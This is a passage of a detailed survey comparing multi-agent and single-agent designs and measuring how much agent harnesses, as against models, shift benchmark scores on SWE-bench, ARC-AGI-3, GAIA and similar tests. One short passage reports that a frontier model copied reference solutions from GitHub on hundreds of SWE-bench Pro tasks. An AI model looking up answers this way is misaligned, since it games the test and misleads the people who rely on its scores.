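Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single pass in 123 comparisons. The advantage disappeared in 53 of these when he compared the system with several independent samples from one model. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these numbers do not represent the whole literature. In his own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds and scored 56.7 per cent, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1 per cent with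 about 14,000 tokens, a difference that could be due to chance. The five debaters all agreed on the same wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent samples.

One long run of reasoning can also match several agents working together. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single model call with five multi-agent designs under the same limit on reasoning tokens. The questions required several facts in succession, and the models had no tools. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call scored an average of 41.8 per cent across four models and two tests, while the best multi-agent design scored 38.8. At 10,000 tokens the two were almost equal, at 42.6 and 42.3. The best multi-agent design did better at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

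Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. When one agent writes a message from a text, the message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. Their argument assumes that a single model makes perfect use of everything in its context, which real models do not. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, a multi-agent design that worked through the question in steps did better than the single call.

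Groups of interacting model calls sometimes score higher than voting on the same computing budget. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* reports that debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than voting on MMLU-Pro with roughly equal computation. Mixture-of-agents, in which further model calls read and combine several answers, scored 2.7 points higher. With a small model, however, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens.

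Differences between single agents and groups of agents are much larger, in both directions, on tasks that require tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, all with the same limit on total steps. On financial analysis, a group with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for a single agent. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, compared with only 17.0 per cent for a group whose agents did not communicate. To build a wall, a single agent needed to look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. A coordinated group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took a single look-up and every agent could already see the inventory. On web browsing, the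 best group design succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for a single agent.

Under Kim and colleagues' limits, the agents did different amounts of work. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the coordinated group averaged 27.7. Extra computation may therefore still explain part of the gain on financial analysis.

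The case for dividing work among agents is strongest for searches through large document collections, where the evidence may not all fit in one context window. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that its multi-agent design beat agents working separately with the same amount of computation, including on a test whose answers require evidence scattered across many web pages. *Argus* (2026), by MiroMind AI, reports that separate searches often find the same evidence, and uses a coordinating model to send each searcher after missing evidence. Its system gained 5.5 percentage points with one searcher and 12.7 with eight, averaged over eight benchmarks. MiroMind trained both the coordinator and the searcher for their roles, so these gains come partly from the models' new weights.

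The best arrangement can also depend on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs that software can formally verify, splitting the task into smaller goals helped Gemini 3, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did better as a single agent working step by step.

### One long run and parallel modes

Long reasoning and repeated attempts both use more tokens, but only long reasoning lets later steps build on earlier ones. A bad start in one separate attempt does not affect the others, and the attempts can run at the same time, so the user need not wait much longer than for one. Any harness can take 40 samples from any model without changing the model. Useful long reasoning depends largely on post-training, so its gains come mostly from the model, even though the user pays for the extra tokens.

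Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. In Tran and Kiela's tests, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 reasoning tokens increased the single call's average accuracy by less than one percentage point, though the models often stopped well before they reached the limit.

Several companies sell parallel computation as a premium mode. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses parallel computation while answering. In the summer of 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same question, and Google launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several ideas at once. At launch, the companies did not disclose the number of attempts per question or the exact rule for combining them, so outsiders could not tell whether the ordinary model would do as well with the same number of tokens and a simple vote. Google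 also said it had trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques to make use of the longer reasoning, so Deep Think's advantage may come partly from training.

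## Experiments that keep the model and swap the surrounding software

Two products built on the same model can differ at once in their instructions, tools, handling of long conversations and rules for stopping. To measure the combined effect of these differences, researchers run the same model in several complete harnesses and compare the scores. An ablation of one component doesn't show this combined effect.

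The results of these experiments seem to contradict each other, mostly because the researchers chose different models and harnesses and measured the variance of different quantities. In an experiment from May 2026, the choice of harness produced almost eight times as much variance in scores as the choice of model. In another, from October, the model explained 2.7 per cent of the variance and the harness 0.3 per cent.

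### Large gaps on public leaderboards

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which changing only the harness changed a model's score a lot. For example, on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of programming tasks like those in SWE-bench Lite, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the tasks in SEAL, a standard harness for comparing models, and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. The best and worst of the six leading models differed by only 4.9 percentage points when all ran in SEAL.

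On an older set of similar tasks, SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6 per cent in the SWE-agent harness and 72 to 75 per cent in xAI's own harness. On SWE-bench Pro, adding a single search subagent raised scores by only about two points, but that was enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The largest gaps come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, and on some benchmarks it compares a specialised harness with a general-purpose one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leaderboard shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 68 per cent on a short version of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, which has a special interface for editing code, and 34 per cent with the general-purpose harness. GPT-5 falls from 46 to 12 per cent, and o4-mini loses nearly 48 points. The model also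 matters a good deal here, since Sonnet 4.5 is 22 points ahead of GPT-5 in both harnesses.

Zhang and colleagues selected these examples to show that large gaps occur, so they don't tell us how common such gaps are. The harnesses also came from different teams and differed in many ways. Some gaps may even result from faults. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a harness can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. For example, a change to OpenAI's interface broke several harnesses when they ran o3 or o4-mini, and the team had to repair them.

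A harness can also raise a score by letting the agent look up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. It is unclear whether similar lookups contributed to Opus 4.5's higher score in Claude Code.

### Splitting the variance between model and harness

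For a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues ran every combination of three models and three harnesses twice on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first harness was deliberately minimal and did not shorten long conversations, retry failed tool calls or check results. The second shortened long conversations and retried failed calls. The third also checked every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

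| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean. GLM-5.1's three scores have a mean of 58.2 and a variance of 29.6. The variances for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 are 12.2 and 13.7, so the average variance between harnesses is 18.5. The same calculation down each column gives the variance between models, which averages 2.4. Dividing 18.5 by 2.4 gives the paper's headline ratio of 7.8.

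Zhang and colleagues also give a formula that splits the total variance into three parts. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, then

Var(B) = Var_M(average of B over harnesses) + Var_H(average of B over models) + interaction.

The first part measures how much the models differ once each model's scores are averaged over the harnesses. The second does the same for the harnesses. The interaction is the remainder, which is large if some harnesses suit some models better than others. The nine scores have a total variance of about 19, of which the harness accounts for 16.7, the interaction for 1.8 and the model for 0.6.

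These numbers depend on how Zhang and colleagues set up the test. They chose the three models because a public leaderboard showed them close together, which keeps the variance between models small. Including the minimal harness also widens the range between harnesses, and without it the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. The researchers limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and they say the 7.8 ratio isn't universal.

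If Kimi K2.6 had scored 30 points lower in every harness, the variance between harnesses would still be 18.5, but the variance between models would be 221, twelve times as large. The main conclusion would then be that the model matters far more than the harness, even though switching harnesses would change each model's score by as much as before.

A different model came first in each harness. Zhang and colleagues count six rank reversals among nine comparisons and treat this as evidence that harnesses suit particular models. Six is the maximum possible with three models and three harnesses, but three equally good models would average 4.5 by chance. Each score comes from only 200 attempts, so its standard error could be as high as 3.5 points, and in the improved harness Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by a single attempt. There is much stronger evidence that the full harness improves on the minimal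 one, because all three models gained at least 8.5 points.

### A preregistered comparison

Starace (2026) published the plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 of these questions up to three times in each of three harnesses. The simplest, ReAct, is a loop of model calls and tool calls. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools.

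The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.5 to 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 53 easier questions, and from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Haiku on the 86 harder ones. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence that the harness made a difference.

The largest gap Starace reports between harnesses is 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, most of which used the two more elaborate harnesses. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. This probably understates how well the elaborate harnesses perform, but excluding the runs may overstate it if the defect mainly affected long runs on difficult questions.

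The harnesses also had different tools, contrary to the plan. ReAct had a web browser that the model operated step by step, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Some of ReAct's disadvantage may therefore come from its tools rather than its loop. Starace also left reasoning off for every model to save money, although many products use it.

The best harness depended on the model. On the harder questions, the design with a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did best when it made a complete plan first. Of the fifteen combinations of model and harness, this one was the most accurate on the harder questions and the cheapest on both question sets.

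*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found a similar dependence in scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It used a statistical method to attribute differences in agents' scores to their models and their harnesses. Picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model. Like Zhang and colleagues' ratio, this comparison depends on which models and harnesses were tested, because the gain from picking the best is larger when the alternatives are poor.

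### One model, 62.7 and 98.6 per cent

The best-known gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people who played the same games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 98.6 per cent in another, both at the highest reasoning setting.

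The two harnesses differ in which parts of its earlier work remain available to the model. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, preserves the model's hidden reasoning tokens between requests, and replaces a long conversation with a compacted version. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize enables code execution or web search only when it declares them, so the extra 36 points did not come from either.

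OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens.

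OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, and its products run them that way. Much of the gap therefore comes from a harness withholding something the model learned to rely on, rather than from software adding an ability. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, a point it also made in its reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

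The amount of reasoning made a great difference in one harness and hardly any in the other.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs, so small differences in this table mean little. In the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because without reasoning it did more of its working in the visible notes, which the harness kept, but that is only a guess.

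Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own first report had also compared them directly. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7 per cent, so about 55 of the 92 points came with the newer model. The other 37 came with the change of harness and a small change in the reasoning setting. Changing the harness first could give a different split, because a harness may not help both models equally.

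Other comparisons also show large differences between models on this test. Claude Opus 5 had set the record in July with 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That is less than half of Astra's score in the Standard harness. Huxiu's *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026), a Chinese report on a seminar about harnesses, gives results for a third harness, called Prime. With it, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5 per cent on the public games and a model called Terra scored 25.7 per cent.

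### Studies that found small differences

The October experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues had repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, many of which could reject a correct solution. They also cut off the agents' web access, then ran three models with downloadable weights in three harnesses on all 642 remaining tasks. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single tool for typing commands and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, also have tools for reading, searching and editing files.

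| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness barely affected GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, did clearly worse in Pi than in either of the other two harnesses.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had little room to improve, since they failed at most 4.4 per cent of the tasks in any harness. But GLM-5.3's score barely changed even on a subset of 51 hard tasks, where it solved 43 or 44 in every harness. On the same subset, Inkling solved 21 tasks in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

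*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 tasks that imitate the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. The tasks took human bankers five hours on average, and a grading program marks the results against about 150 criteria per task. In three open-source harnesses, OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0, 53.2 and 52.9 per cent, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.2 scored 54.5, 56.1 and 56.7 per cent. Both models missed nearly half of the available marks, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why their scores differed so little between harnesses.

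In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested the same three families of harness on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 per cent of them in Goose and 50 per cent in each of the other two. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38 per cent in Goose and 46 per cent in each of the others. With only 50 tasks, chance could just about explain the eight-point gap.

In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on whether AI companies' own products beat its simpler harnesses. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and uses further model calls to rate them.

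To allow for chance, METR recalculated the horizons many times on random resamples of its data. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the comparison could have missed a moderate real difference. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its result.

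Most people who use Claude Code and Codex check in on the work, but METR's tasks run with nobody present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many of these runs by offering to do more if the user wanted. Despite METR's result, these products may therefore still work better than a simple loop for a programmer who answers the agent's questions.

### Single outcomes and average scores

Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8 is based on the variance of average scores, whereas Dan and colleagues' figure of 0.3 per cent in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is based on the variance of single outcomes, where each attempt counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

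Even a large difference in success rates explains little of the variance in the outcomes of single attempts. Suppose one harness solves 60 per cent of tasks and another solves 40 per cent, with equal numbers of attempts. Half of all attempts succeed, so the variance of the outcomes is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each harness's success rate is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance between harnesses is 0.1², or 0.01. The choice of harness explains only 4 per cent of the variance (0.01 / 0.25), even though the better harness solves 50 per cent more tasks.

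In Dan and colleagues' data, the task accounts for 31.7 per cent of the variance in single outcomes, the model for 2.65 per cent, the harness for 0.29 per cent and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36 per cent. The other 65 per cent is variation between runs on particular tasks. Every combination of model and harness attempted the same 642 tasks, so averaging over them removes the task's share. It also shrinks the variation between runs to almost nothing. Of the variance that remains, the model accounts for about 80 per cent, the harness for 9 per cent and the interaction for 11 per cent.

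The conversion also works in the other direction. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the harness accounts for 88 per cent of the variance in average scores but would account for only about 0.7 per cent of the variance in single outcomes, which is close to Dan and colleagues' 0.3 per cent. Comparing the published figures directly would greatly exaggerate how much the two experiments disagree.

They still disagree widely, at 88 per cent and 9 per cent. Four of the studies ran every model in every harness and published all the scores, so the same calculation works for each. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers show the gap between the best and worst scores when only the harness changed and when only the model changed. The last column divides the average variance between harnesses by the average variance between models.

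| Study | Harness changed | Model changed | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.5–13.0 points | 2.5–5.0 points | 7.8 |
| Vats and Golev | 2–8 points | 4–10 points | 0.69 |
| Dan and colleagues | 0.9–7.5 points | 6.1–12.5 points | 0.22 |
| Lau and colleagues | 0.3–2.2 points | 1.5–3.8 points | 0.21 |

### Why the remaining results differ

The spread is partly due to how similar the chosen models were. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Inkling was much weaker than the other two models and accounted for most of the variance between models. Without Inkling, both variances drop below half a squared point and are nearly equal.

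But the harness doesn't always matter more than the model, even when the models are similar. The two models in Lau and colleagues' experiment were never more than four points apart, yet they still differed by more than the harnesses did. Zhang and colleagues wrote that such a result, on long tasks with comparable models, would count against their thesis. An experiment with only two models and three harnesses is too small to refute their claim about what often happens.

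The quality of the worst harness seems to matter more. OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose are finished products that can all run code, edit files and manage a long conversation. Swapping one for another changed scores by 0 to 8 points in the two studies that used all three. The larger gaps usually involve a harness that lacks something important. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness had no way to recover from errors, and the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 discarded the model's hidden reasoning.

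But a simple harness can work well. With mini-swe-agent's single command tool, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95 per cent of Dan and colleagues' tasks, and METR's simple ReAct loop did as well as Claude Code. These harnesses had fewer features, but the models could still do everything the tasks required. These comparisons do not establish whether models need less help from a harness as they improve.

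A harness also has to suit the task and the model. The general-purpose harness that halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on programming tasks was built for several kinds of benchmark, while SWE-agent was built for editing code. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so testing both models with only one of these harnesses would have put one model at a disadvantage.

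A company that moves from a harness that loses essential information to a sound one can raise its score by 30 points or more. Moving from one sound harness to another usually changes the score by a few points, but the change can be larger, as with Inkling (7.5 points) and Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro (9.5 points). Swapping the model can also have a small or a huge effect, depending on the two models, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show.

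### Differences in cost and time

Harnesses with nearly equal scores can use quite different amounts of tokens and time. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although its scores were within two points of each other. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses, so the difference between harnesses depended on the model. In Lau and colleagues' banking tasks, GPT-5.2 took an average of 16 minutes in OpenCode and 30 minutes in OpenHands, where its score was slightly lower.

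Vats and Golev report a much larger difference in token use. By their count, with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,000, a ratio of about 40 to 1. They say the harnesses report tokens differently but consider the ratio robust.

This is doubtful because Goose's total probably leaves out much of what the model read. Goose solved about half the tasks and took 18 turns per task on average, so 28,000 tokens per solved task comes to roughly 750 tokens per turn. The instructions, tool descriptions and earlier conversation included in every model call would usually exceed that by themselves. Lau and colleagues also found OpenCode faster and cheaper than Goose, the reverse of their order by token use. OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens in the same way, and their token use differed by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other, in line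 with the other studies.

Vats and Golev also cite an earlier result from Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 per cent with 256.9 million input tokens in one harness and 57.8 per cent with 3.9 million in another. The same doubt about how tokens were counted may apply to these figures.

A better harness can be cheaper as well as more accurate. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's run cost $17,332 in the Provider Adapter harness and $26,098 in the Standard harness. According to ARC Prize, on the games solved in both, the Provider Adapter run used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast because the model did not have to repeat its earlier thinking. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports a similar result for a harness that revises its own instructions and tools during a game. With the same model on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, it scored 20.5 per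 cent for $774, while the Hermes harness scored 8.3 per cent for $5,674. Karten was testing his own design, so the choice of Hermes for comparison deserves some caution.

The harness can also change how runs fail. Vats and Golev sorted the failed runs by cause and found a similar pattern with both models. Goose usually stopped without a solution, while OpenCode ran out of time more often. OpenHands accepted a wrong solution as finished in 14 of its 100 runs, which the other two never did. Someone using OpenHands would therefore have to check finished work more carefully, even though its overall success rate was the same as OpenCode's.

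## Whether stronger models need less surrounding software

Early harnesses prompted models to plan, check their work and retry after errors, because the models seldom did these things unprompted. Current models often do. If training has taught models to do this work themselves, the advantage of an elaborate harness over a simple one should shrink as models improve. The evidence for this is mixed, and it is hard to interpret because the best models have little room to improve on many of the tests.

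### A strong model and a cheap one

Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, had coding agents build the same web service. The service had to handle product searches, validate the data it received from another system, and publish the first product it found to a message queue. Jain used "harness" to mean an extra layer on top of the coding agent, made up of interface specifications, examples, and tools that tested the program while the agent was still writing it. Each model built the service ten times with this layer and ten times without it. A run succeeded only if the finished service passed all 178 acceptance tests.

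GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten runs both with and without the extra layer. With the layer, it used about ten times as many tokens, took 20 minutes instead of 7, and cost $2.68 per run instead of $0.41. Jain had expected the layer to save tokens. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in only three of ten runs without the layer and in all ten with it. Luna with the layer cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it.

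If the layer had no effect on Luna, chance would produce a difference this large only about three times in a thousand. Sol's result is harder to interpret because Sol passed all ten runs, which left no room for improvement. Ten passes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. On a more difficult service, Sol might need the extra checks as much as Luna did on this one.

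### Thirteen models in two harnesses

Ramp, which sells finance software to businesses, ran coding models in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a command line. In the blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) reanalysed the results. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each scored 9.8 percentage points lower in the generic harness, and Grok 4.7 scored 9.0 points lower. Claude Fable 5.2 lost only 0.4 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4.

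micjm compared these changes with each model's score on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Across 13 models, those with higher scores tended to lose less. The trend explains about 30 per cent of the variation, and chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 5 per cent of the time (p = 0.051).

Much of the variation has some other cause. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index score, 41 and 42, but Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and Terra lost 9.8. The two models that lost most are OpenAI's and the two that lost least are Anthropic's, so differences in how the two companies build harnesses or train models could explain part of the trend.

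### The shrinking range on SWE-bench Verified

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent across six harnesses, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 per cent across three. The range seems to have shrunk from 20 points to 4.4, but neither figure is reliable.

The later range combines scores from two models. The 73.2 per cent is from Opus 4, and the higher scores are from Opus 4.5. Opus 4 scored 67.6 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, so its scores varied by at least 5.6 points. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6 per cent in OpenHands, a gap of only 0.8 points, but it scored 74.4 per cent in mini-SWE-agent with less reasoning.

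The earlier range depends on a single score of 33.6 per cent. That score is dated June 2024, whereas other entries use a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so this range may also mix two models. The other five harnesses scored between 49.0 and 53.6 per cent. Without the 33.6, the range was 4.6 points for the old model and 4.4 for the new ones, so it barely narrowed.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by keeping the same two harnesses and changing the model. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. The lead would have shrunk somewhat anyway, because the newer model left fewer failures to fix. But OpenHands also fixed a smaller share of those failures, about 16 per cent instead of 29.

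Hu and colleagues then ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, using both mini-SWE-agent and a more elaborate harness, OpenCode. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model cannot use an elaborate harness properly and that a strong one can often manage without it.

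### Harder tasks reverse the pattern

In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Only the newest models in Hu and colleagues' study consistently benefited from OpenCode on ProgramBench. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode added less than 3 points to either model's score.

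Hu and colleagues think developers may have trained models specifically on repairs like those in SWE-bench, which would make the models less dependent on a harness for such repairs. On ProgramBench, however, subagents designed for the task, such as one that compares the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points to Qwen3.7-Max's score and 4.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. General-purpose subagents lowered both models' scores. Compressing the conversation also lowered them, probably because it removed details the models needed later.

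In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long inputs, weaker models usually gained more from a harness. The best harness added 38.5 points for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored zero without one, and 8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which started at 60 per cent. Sol's average gain was small, but harnesses had large effects on particular tasks. On a task of finding the odd memo out, mini-SWE-agent raised Sol's score from 44 to 100 per cent, while OpenCode lowered it to 10 per cent.

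### Strong models that vary widely

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 67 multilingual office tasks, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model, got 92.3 points out of 100 in the Claude Code harness but only 69.8 in Codex. GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1 and 79.0 in all four harnesses.

These scores come from the best of three runs. Taking the best of three attempts at each task instead reduces Opus 4.8's gap from 22.5 points to 14.1, which is still large. GLM-5.2 got its best score with Codex, so Codex was not simply the worst harness.

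A broader study found that the answer depends on the test. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks: general work at a command line (TUA-Bench), professional work (ALE-CLI), and difficult command-line problems (Terminal-Bench 4). The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst harness.

| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
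|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 10 | 6 |

On TUA-Bench, the scores of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, varied least between harnesses, as the absorption theory predicts. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 varied most, solving 57 per cent of the tasks in OpenHands and 30 per cent in Pi. GPT-6 Astra did better in Pi, solving 60 per cent there and 49 per cent in OpenHands. DeepSeek V4 Pro varied little because it solved fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks in any harness. Each model attempted each task only once, so gaps of a few points may be chance, but Claude's 27-point gap amounts to 17 of the 63 tasks.

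On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the spread in scores across harnesses does not obviously narrow for stronger models either. In Guo and colleagues' analysis of the public leaderboard, GPT-5's scores ranged over 15.7 points across harnesses, and those of the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged over 20.8. Different teams submitted these results, so other things varied besides the harness.

Finished products seem to make less difference to a strong model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the test. Switching the model changed the outcome of 26 per cent.

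Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of those 45 tasks in every harness, so it still had room to improve. Liu and Han also tested altered versions of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, or going back to a release from a year earlier each changed the result by at most one task. The model could evidently work about as well with whichever tools remained.

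The weaker models in this study did not all depend heavily on the harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within two points of one another on a larger set of 445 tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit.

Extra instructions can also worsen a model's performance. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested six models on 24 small tasks with short, moderate and strict instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 95.8 per cent with the short instructions to 58.3 per cent with the moderate ones, and every additional failure was an answer in the wrong format. Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning on, did best with the strict instructions. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so this is only preliminary evidence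 against the simple rule that stronger models need less guidance.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights and found that how the harness's advantage changed with model size depended on the baseline used to measure it. With one measure, the data were consistent with the advantage either rising or falling. It argues that a convincing test needs tasks the strongest models still fail, and either several model families at every size or a comparison within one family.

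### How training absorbs a harness's work

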